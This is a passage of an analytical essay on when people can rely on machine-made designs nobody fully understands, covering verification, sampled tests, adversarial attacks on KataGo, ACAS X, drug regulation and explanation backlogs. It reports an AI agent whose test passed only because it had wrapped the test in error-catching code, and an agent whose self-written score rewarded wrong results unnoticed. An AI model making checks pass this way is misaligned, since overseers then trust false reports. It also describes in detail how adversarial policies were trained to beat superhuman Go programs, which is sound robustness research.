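| Sampled tests | Failures are probably rare among inputs like those in the sample | Real inputs differ from the sample, or somebody looks for failures on purpose |
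| Monitoring in use | People have a chance to notice failures and withdraw the design | The first failures do harm, or nobody notices them |

### Checking every input

A sorting network, the fixed series of compare-and-swap steps that AlphaDev's routines competed with, can be checked completely. Four numbers can arrive in 24 orders, but 31 numbers can arrive in about 8 × 10³³, too many to test one by one. *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) gives the classical zero-one principle, which states that a network sorts every input if it sorts every sequence of zeros and ones. Testing those sequences takes 16 tests for four numbers and about 2.1 billion for 31, which a computer can manage.

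*An Improved Subsumption Testing Algorithm for the Optimal-Size Sorting Network Problem* (2017) gives a network for four numbers with five steps. Each step puts the smaller of two numbers in the earlier position. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, it works like this:

```
start                        1 0 1 0
compare positions 1 and 2    0 1 1 0
compare positions 3 and 4    0 1 0 1
compare positions 2 and 4    0 1 0 1
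compare positions 1 and 3    0 1 0 1
compare positions 2 and 3    0 0 1 1
```

The network also sorts the other 15 binary inputs. Without its last step, it would fail on four of the 16, including this one.

To see why zeros and ones are enough, suppose the shortened network receives 1, 3, 2, 4. It leaves them in that order, with the 3 wrongly ahead of the 2. Now replace every number below 3 with a zero and every other number with a one, which turns the input into 0, 1, 0, 1. The replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so taking the smaller of two numbers and then replacing it gives the same result as replacing both and then taking the smaller:

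```
f(min(a, b)) = min(f(a), f(b))     and likewise for max
```

The network therefore produces the same pattern as before, with a one where the 3 was and a zero where the 2 was, so this output is also out of order. The same argument works for any network and any input it fails to sort, so every faulty network fails on at least one binary input. This means that a network that passes all the binary tests sorts every input correctly.

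The argument depends on the design consisting only of compare-and-swap steps. Suppose a routine sorts three numbers correctly, except that it reverses three different numbers given in ascending order. It would pass all eight binary tests, because zeros and ones can't supply three different values. AlphaDev could write programs that were not sorting networks, so binary tests alone would have been risky. So even a complete check can depend on knowing something about how the design works.

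Using a design without an explanation also depends on checking the right thing. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI agent that chose its own research problems and wrote its own programs to judge the answers. In one run, it produced a 180-step sorting network for 31 numbers, equal to the best known, for $7.59. The network passed both the agent's checker and one that a separate agent wrote without seeing the first. But in one of the system's three autonomous runs, the score rewarded the wrong results, and none of the checks caught the error.

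### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Nobody could test a file-reading program on every possible file. The number of different files smaller than 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. A formal proof can cover them all because it is based on what they have in common.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test reaches the library through a small program called an entry point, and Anthropic turned the test's expected outcome into a statement to prove.

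According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, the proof assistant that checked the four-colour theorem under an earlier name, checked the proofs. The project took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

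The proofs are far too long to read. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. Users have to trust Rocq to check the reasoning, but they can read the statement Claude proved, which has several limits.

The proofs apply to programs running on a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor under Linux. They rely on mathematical models of the processor and Linux, and an error in either model could invalidate the guarantee. Most phones and computers use ARM or x86 processors. Compiling the same library for one of those produces different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. They also don't cover any part of a library that the 239 programs never reach.

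A more basic limit is that a program can avoid crashing and still be wrong. A sorting function that returned every list unchanged would exit normally every time. Programmers call this a logic bug, where the software breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out by proof, someone would first have to write down the unstated rules.

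Keles would therefore like people to say which properties of a piece of software have been verified, rather than call it "formally verified". When a proof took experts years, readers could assume that the property was worth proving, because the experts' reputations depended on it and other researchers examined the work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of verified software perhaps a thousandfold, which makes that assumption unsafe.

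Still, the limits of the library proofs are explicit, unlike those of a record of passed tests. A programmer who wants to run a library on several threads can see that the proof's guarantee no longer applies.

### What a sample can establish

A design that fails on one input in 1,000 has about a 5% chance (0.999 to the power 3,000) of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests. If a design passes them all, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, passing n random tests in a row makes a failure rate above 3/n unlikely. AlphaDev's routine for unpacking compressed integers passed 80 tests. Even if the researchers had picked those inputs at random, the result would not have ruled out a failure rate of about one in 27.

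The rule assumes that the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs. If the users change, or an attacker chooses the inputs, the calculation no longer applies, however large n was.

Tests can also pass when the software has a bug. Anthropic describes an AI agent whose test of some software passed. The agent then noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that catches errors. When it removed this code, the test failed, which led to the discovery of a bug.

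### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the program researchers used to measure the improvement of professional Go players, had beaten other superhuman programs. Players had practised against it and analysed games with it since its release in 2019. As far as anyone knows, nobody had exploited the flaw that researchers found in 2022.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the adversary learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

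The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers understood this trick, so they could write a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found an attack that was harder to fix. It places a group of stones for KataGo to surround with a ring of its own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring and doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

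The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo looked at 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. Yet human amateurs could beat the adversary.

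People could also copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to use.

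KataGo's earlier results were accurate, but its opponents had been trying to play good Go, which rarely produces rings of this kind. A few months of searching for failures exposed the flaw, which a million more games against such opponents might not have done.

### Repairs that did not hold

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share (at first 0.08%) of its training games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to a later version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

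*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and tried two more repairs. The table gives results from both studies.

| KataGo version | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
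| December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | New attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, then can't capture one back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. More search protects against this attack better than against rings.

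The nine-round repair was more thorough than the first. The researchers alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the last version of KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had already met. Yet a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for that version, beat it 81% of the time. To a person, the rings look much alike, and one is no harder to defend against than another. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

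The third repair tested a theory about the cause. A group of stones is captured when it has no liberties (empty points next to it). According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer David Wu suggested that the network had learned a way of counting liberties that works on groups shaped like a tree but fails on a ring. *Go has been un-solved* attributes the error to the network's convolutional design, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that instead used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but ring attacks beat it too.

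Convolution is therefore not a necessary cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining explanation. A program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore positions that neither would create, so it gets little practice with rings. Wang and colleagues also found a few parts of the network whose activity changes sharply when a single stone completes a ring, and retraining altered the same parts. Nobody has yet worked out the faulty calculation itself.

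Players can still recognise a ring and distrust KataGo's estimate there, even though nobody can say exactly why the estimate is wrong. They know to do this only because somebody attacked the program. The latest network in these studies is from May 2024, so the studies don't establish how vulnerable current versions are.

### ACAS X: a collision-avoidance table computed by optimisation

Aviation engineers have used a machine-made design where a failure could kill hundreds of people, and they looked for failures in the design before releasing it. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The older version, TCAS II, follows rules that engineers wrote and revised over decades. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed its successor, ACAS X, for the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated.

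The engineers supplied two things. One was a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. The other was a list of costs, with a very high cost for a near collision (passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and small costs for disturbing the crew or reversing earlier advice. The state s of an encounter includes the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time until they come close horizontally, and any advice already given. The computer then finds the lowest expected cost J for every state:

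```
J(s) = minimum over advice a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]
```

Here C is the immediate cost of giving advice a, and P is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′ next. As with a chess tablebase, the computer works backwards from the end of the encounter. Suppose a near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. If silence leaves a 2% chance of a near collision, its expected cost is 0.02. If telling the pilot to climb reduces that chance to 0.1%, its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, so the table contains "climb". If the engineers had set the cost of an alert at 0.05, the table would contain silence instead.

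The finished table has millions of entries, and no one can read it as a set of rules. Every entry has the same general explanation, that it has the lowest expected cost under the model. That explanation is faithful, but it doesn't reveal where the advice is bad, because bad advice comes from mistakes in the model or the costs. So engineers reviewed those inputs and tested the table in three ways.

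The developers simulated very large numbers of encounters based on radar recordings of real traffic. When they disliked the resulting advice, they adjusted the costs or the model and recomputed the table, which is easier than finding the right change among hundreds of interacting rules.

Near collisions are so rare in ordinary simulations that most runs teach engineers nothing about them. Ritchie Lee and colleagues therefore developed adaptive stress testing, which they applied to ACAS X in 2015. Their program controls chance events in the simulation, such as a pilot's slow response, and learns to find the most probable series of events that ends in a near collision. Engineers can study those cases and decide whether to change the design. Wang and colleagues used much the same idea to attack KataGo, but only after people had been using KataGo for three years.

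The third kind of evidence came from formal analysis. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved which advice is safe in which positions, under assumptions such as limits on how long a pilot takes to respond and how hard the aircraft then accelerates. They compared the theorem with advice from a version of ACAS X still in development and found conflicts. Engineers could then investigate those specific entries in the table before airliners used them, even though the theorem did not explain the table.

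A version for drones had a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce its advice in a few megabytes. This made the advice harder to check, because the networks accept any value in a range, while the table had a finite number of entries. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a new method, Reluplex, to prove several safety properties of these networks. It also found inputs that violated at least one other property.

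People could use ACAS X without understanding each entry in its table, but they had to agree on what counts as bad advice and have a realistic simulator. KataGo's developer had an exact simulator, since the rules of Go are simple, but still missed the program's weakness with ring-shaped groups because nobody had searched for it. For ACAS X, the remaining risk comes mostly from what the simulator leaves out.

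### What the law asks of medicines and AI systems

Drug regulators have long accepted products that nobody can fully explain. Since 1962, US law has required a manufacturer to provide evidence that a drug is safe and substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it works. The manufacturer does not have to know how the drug works, but if the mechanism is unknown, the label must state this. Lithium, which the Food and Drug Administration approved for mania in 1970, still has such a label. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971.

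Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or lending, to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organisation using the system, such as a bank, not the loan applicant. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and arrangements for human oversight. Information that helps explain an output is required only where applicable.

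This is weaker than requiring someone to understand the design before use. A bank may be able to interpret a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of repayment without knowing how the system calculated it, so an opaque system with thorough instructions could probably comply. The Act also covers AI systems rather than everything they produce, so it would probably not apply to a sorting routine or an antenna designed by such a system.

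Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's legislators have agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. It is therefore not yet clear how courts or regulators will interpret it.

The drug rule requires better evidence of performance, while Article 13 requires more information about how to use the result. Users can learn from the drug label when the explanation is missing, and a similar notice would suit machine-made designs of any kind.

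### London's argument for accuracy and the limits of trials

The philosopher Alex John London defends the medical approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why, and that their theories about why are often incomplete or wrong. A hospital that chose explainable systems over more accurate ones could therefore harm patients to get explanations that are less reliable than they seem. London prefers rigorous tests of whether a system does its job.

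Heart medicine offers a case in his favour. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. The reasoning was plausible enough to persuade doctors, and the drugs did suppress the beats. Doctors learned of the harm only when a trial in the late 1980s compared two of the drugs with a placebo. Patients taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking the placebo.

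The usual reply is that a trial can't cover conditions nobody thought to test. Terfenadine, an allergy drug that went on sale in the United States in 1985, passed its trials and was safe for most people. Several years later, doctors began to report dangerous heart rhythms in patients who also took certain antibiotics or antifungals. The liver normally converts almost all terfenadine into another substance before it reaches the heart. The antibiotics and antifungals blocked the enzyme that does this, so terfenadine built up in the blood.

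The drug was therefore safe only if the enzyme worked, just as AlphaDev's building block needs ordered inputs. Monitoring revealed the problem only after patients had been harmed. The explanation, unlike further monitoring, allowed doctors to predict which other drugs would be dangerous in combination, and it pointed to a replacement. The liver turns terfenadine into a substance that relieves allergies without the same effect on the heart, and manufacturers now sell that substance as fexofenadine.

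This case doesn't refute London, because a demand for explanation might not have prevented the harm. Researchers could have known how terfenadine relieves allergies and still overlooked what happens when the liver can't process it. An explanation is useful only if it includes the part that fails. London's own answer to the reply is to restrict each system to the specific tasks people have tested it on.

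That restriction works only if people can tell when the task has changed. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model, a neural network, had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that people can read.

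Another readable model, a list of rules learned from the same records, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment had saved many of them. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, but using it to send those patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

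The researchers accepted a lower score and rejected the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might contain others that nobody could see. In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and his colleagues published a readable model of pneumonia risk that slightly outperformed both logistic regression and an opaque method on their data. It had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, but this time a doctor could find that part of the model and correct it.

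## When explanation falls behind: rates, backlog and dependence

The pneumonia researchers had a handful of models to examine and could take their time. An organisation that adopts new designs every month has to explain them just as fast, or it will rely on more and more designs that nobody understands. Whether it can keep up depends on how quickly designs arrive, how long they stay in use and how much work each explanation takes. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate how these factors interact.

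### What a delay costs

Suppose a design brings a steady benefit from the day people start using it until a fixed date, when something better replaces it. If they spend the first three months explaining it before using it, they lose three months of benefit. They could instead immediately use a readable substitute that provides three quarters of the benefit, but they would then lose 25% of the total, however long the design lasts.

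| Time until replacement | Loss from waiting three months | Loss from using the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 25% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 25% | 25% |
| 60 months | 5% | 25% |

Waiting is the better choice only for designs that last more than a year. AlphaDev's sorting routines have lasted much longer. The 74 days between Gelmi's proposal and the merge were less than 5% of the time from the proposal to August 2026, when the library still used the code.

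When each design improves on the last, the percentages can make waiting look worse than it is, because they measure only what a new design adds to the one already in use. If a new routine appears every six months and saves ten more processor-hours a day than the one before, a maintainer who always waits three months is ten hours a day behind for half the time. That averages five hours a day and never grows. A maintainer who always uses a substitute with three quarters of the total saving loses 2.5 hours a day with the first routine, 5 with the second and 7.5 with the third. From the third routine on, waiting loses fewer processor-hours, even though each routine lasts only six months.

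This works only if the wait stays at three months, and it won't if designs arrive faster than people can explain them.

### How a queue forms

Imagine a team that can explain ten designs a month on average and takes them in order of arrival. Designs arrive at random times, and some take much longer to explain than others. Under the standard assumptions for such a queue, the average time between a design's arrival and its finished explanation is:

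```
average wait in months = 1 / (μ − λ)
```

Here μ is the number of designs the team can explain each month, and λ is the number that arrive each month. Multiplying the wait by λ gives the average number of designs without a finished explanation.

| Arrivals per month | Average wait | Designs not yet explained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a month | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 99 |

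Increasing arrivals by about 4%, from 9.5 to 9.9, makes the wait five times as long. The team can't store the capacity it doesn't use in quiet weeks, so it needs spare capacity to catch up when several hard designs arrive together. A manager who saw that about 119 designs arrived in a year and that the team could explain 120 would have no reason to expect a ten-month wait.

The team never catches up if more than ten designs arrive each month. If 12 arrive each month, the number of unexplained designs grows by two a month and reaches 120 after five years, unless some go out of use.

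Now suppose that 20 designs arrive each month and that a tenth of all designs, explained or not, go out of use each month:

```
monthly change in backlog = 20 − 10 − (0.1 × backlog)
```

The backlog stops changing when it reaches 100 designs. From then on, the team explains ten designs a month while ten others go out of use unexplained, so half of all designs never get an explanation even though the backlog is stable.

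The same arithmetic affects the two approaches differently. If people use designs first and explain them later, the 100 designs are an explanation backlog, in use with unknown limits. Under an advance requirement, people may not use those 100 designs yet, and half of all designs become obsolete before anyone may use them. The organisation loses those obsolete designs completely, so the legibility tax is no longer mainly a delay.

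People can also lose explanations they once had. Many banks still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that few universities teach, and most of the people who wrote those programs have left. If the team in the example lost 5% of its explanations each month because staff left or records were poor, its backlog would settle at about 133 designs instead of 100.

### When designs depend on one another

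So far, the model treats each design as separate. In the July 2019 essay that introduced the term intellectual debt, Zittrain argued that judging the risk one design at a time is a mistake. One unexplained answer may do no harm, but machine-learning systems produce data that other systems take in, so they can affect each other even if nobody connected them on purpose.

Zittrain's example involves two pricing rules that anyone could understand. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new copy of an ordinary book about flies cost more than $1.7 million on Amazon. One seller was setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other was charging 1.27059 times the first seller's price, and Eisen suspected that it had no copy and would have to buy one. Together, the two rules multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round. Starting at $50, it would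 have passed $1.7 million in 44 rounds.

A team that explained the two rules separately might have found nothing wrong with either. Checking designs in pairs is much more work, since ten designs form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Terfenadine and the antifungal drugs were one dangerous pair among a very large number of harmless ones. Combinations of three or more add still more cases to check, and Zittrain expects the number of tests needed to find bad drug interactions to grow exponentially.

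Dependence can also make each explanation take longer. If design C uses the output of B, and B uses the output of A, explaining C may require explaining A and B first. Suppose that every new design in the earlier example relied on one unexplained predecessor of its own, which took just as long to explain. The team would explain only five new designs a month instead of ten. It could no longer keep up with eight arrivals a month, which used to mean a two-week wait.

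The work doesn't always multiply like this. If 50 designs rely on the same predecessor, explaining it once helps with all of them. And people who build on a component often need to know only what it does and under what conditions it works. A programmer can reuse AlphaDev's swap function, for example, without knowing why it works. A mathematician can build on a theorem without following its proof if Lean has checked it. But nobody could safely build on Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, because nobody could state the conditions under which it works.

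OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows on a small scale how a fault can spread from one result to others. The company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena, none of the three came with Lean code, which would very probably have exposed the error. The fault was easy to trace because the papers listed what they depended on and appeared together. If other researchers had spent a year building on the construction, many more results might have failed with it.

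### How fast new mathematics arrives

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a model whose training had begun on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The 722 manuscripts followed two weeks later. Mathematicians had far more to read in October than in August, but these figures don't give a reliable growth rate, because the ten results were a selection and the 372 problems include some on which the model only made progress.

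The machine's share of the work was small by comparison. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If a specialist needed one working week to understand the results on each of the 372 problems, the full set would take one person about eight years. Specialists can divide that work, but only a few are likely to know any one subject well enough to do it.

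Even checking fell behind. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report from three days after the release, says that OpenAI had revised 14 manuscripts besides the three it withdrew, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but they include only faults already found, so the true share could be much higher. Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with Lean code. More than a month after the release, Xena wrote that nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed to establish what that code proves.

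One result from the release, on Landau–Siegel zeros, shows that explanation can also be fast. These zeros are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, and mathematicians had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians posted a series of simpler proofs within weeks. Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and others used AI to simplify it further. A version by Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, is three pages long. Barreto was trying to use more elementary, classical methods, and the proof became shorter as a result.

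Another OpenAI proof had already implied that these zeros don't exist, so the mathematicians wanted the simpler proofs to understand the result rather than to confirm it. But Quanta names five people who worked on new versions of this one famous result, and few of the other 371 problems are likely to get as much attention. This success is evidence of how quickly people can explain a result when many of them want to, but it is weak evidence of how long an explanation takes on average.

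### How fast new code arrives

Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need more than 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Hiring more engineers wouldn't help, because the 45-fold increase is per engineer. Unless engineers were hardly reading one another's code before, they must now be reading much of it faster or not at all.

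The number of designs that need explaining has probably grown less than 45-fold. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. A thousand lines of routine tests may need less explanation than the six lines of AlphaDev's swap function. Even so, if only a tenth of the growth were code that somebody should understand, a team that was coping comfortably in 2024 would be far past its capacity.

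Employees outside engineering have the same difficulty. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Instead, employees build tools to track the agents and monitor the process. Monitoring can reveal that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't explain what the agents made.

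Evidence from other companies suggests that reviews slow down as output grows. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98% more code changes and took 91% longer to review each one. This was a vendor's comparison, not an experiment. Reviewers may have been reading more carefully, but a review queue close to capacity would also lengthen review times.

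People may also understand less of the code they do work on. In an experiment published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half of them had an AI assistant. They finished only slightly sooner than the others, and averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for those without the assistant. The study was small and its participants were learning something new, so experienced programmers might lose less. But it suggests that even the person who submits AI-written code can't always explain it to a reviewer, who then has to work it out from scratch.

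### Explaining only what is reused or dangerous

A team that can't explain everything can choose what to explain. Zittrain is happy to use a machine's pizza recipe without a theory of why the toppings go together, but he wants an explanation for health predictions. He proposes a "balance sheet" of intellectual debt, a record of where people have used unexplained answers, so that researchers know which ones most need explaining.

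Suppose that four of the 20 designs arriving each month are dangerous or widely reused, and the team drops other work whenever one of them arrives. The average wait for those four is 1/(10 − 4) of a month, or about five days. The team has time left for six of the other 16, so ten designs a month still go unexplained and the backlog is still 100, but it now consists entirely of the less important designs.

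But the team has to sort the designs before anyone understands them. If it wrongly puts one in ten of the important designs in the less important group, about three a year will go out of use without an explanation, after people have relied on them for months. Terfenadine might well have been one of them, since an allergy drug that had passed its trials did not look urgent.

A design's importance can also change after it has been sorted. AlphaDev's swap function, for example, is riskier in a new program than in the library's own sorting routines. A team could therefore require an explanation whenever someone wants to reuse a design, not only when it first arrives. The work would then happen before the new use depends on the design, and the person who wants to reuse it would have a reason to help. The team would need a record of unexplained designs, which Zittrain's balance sheet would provide.

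Mathematicians already choose what to explain, mainly according to what interests them. That is reasonable in mathematics, but it would work poorly in a hospital or a software library, where everything else may depend on the least interesting component.

### Adopting fewer designs

An organisation can also limit how many designs it accepts. If the team accepts only eight of the 20 designs each month, the average wait falls to half a month and no lasting backlog forms. If all 20 are equally useful, refusing 12 gives up 60% of the benefit, but the loss is much smaller if a few designs provide most of the benefit and people can identify them from test results.

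Where designs replace one another, people can skip versions. A maintainer who adopts every second routine has half as many to explain, and each stays in use twice as long, so a three-month wait for an explanation matters less. In the earlier series, where each routine saved ten hours a day more than the last, skipping every second one would reduce the savings by an average of five hours a day, not counting any loss from waiting for explanations.

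Slowing down is harder when other people control the supply. 金融界 reports that the day after OpenAI's release, a group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI complained that nobody had asked for the work and that publishing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power. The group urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Even if they do, anyone can still use a published proof. A company that refuses unexplained designs has a similar problem if its competitors accept them.

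Anthropic says in its filing that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build its successors entirely autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding, according to Europa Press. It also warns that the data it uses to measure its pace of development arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened. An organisation that plans to slow down when explanation falls behind faces the same risk. When it is already explaining designs at close to its full capacity, a small rise in the number arriving greatly lengthens the wait, and the backlog may be large before anyone decides to act.

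### Letting AI write the explanations

AI could help people explain more designs, as well as adding to the number that need explaining. Suppose that finding the explanation takes four fifths of the work of explaining a design, and reading and checking it takes the other fifth. If AI did all the finding, the team in the example could handle 50 designs a month instead of ten. With 20 new designs arriving each month, the average wait would fall to about a day.

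The limit would then be how fast people can read and check the designs. A capacity of fifty designs a month is more than enough for 20 arrivals, but if arrivals grew 45-fold from eight a month, there would be 360. Faster explanation by machines would not help unless it also reduced the time people spend on each design. Even the shortened Riemann proof is too long for most people to read.

AI can check explanations too, though several models may make the same mistake. The mathematician Najib Idrissi gives promising AI arguments to two or three other models, asks them to find errors, and then reads the arguments critically himself. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that the models' objections often save time, but that their agreement doesn't settle whether an argument is right, because their errors are not independent. If three models each independently miss a certain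 kind of error 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they miss it in the same cases, all three will still miss it 20% of the time.

Whether people learn from an AI explanation seems to depend on what they do with it. Bryce Kerr, a mathematician who produced another of the new proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros, told Quanta that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions averaged at least 65% on the quiz, while those who left most of the work to it averaged less than 40%. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the programmers themselves. But both cases suggest that people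 who get the most from an explanation still do much of the thinking themselves, which takes time.

An organisation shouldn't count a design as explained just because AI has written an explanation and somebody has opened it. Kim and Lee, for example, did not test whether people could find the mistakes in their translator's text. If a team's readers are no better at predicting a design's failures or spotting altered copies with the explanation than without it, the design should go back into the backlog.

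AI-written explanations save the most human time when they contain short claims that a computer can check. For example, a computer could confirm the precondition of AlphaDev's swap function by trying every possible order of three numbers. A programmer would then only have to read and remember that one condition before using the function elsewhere.
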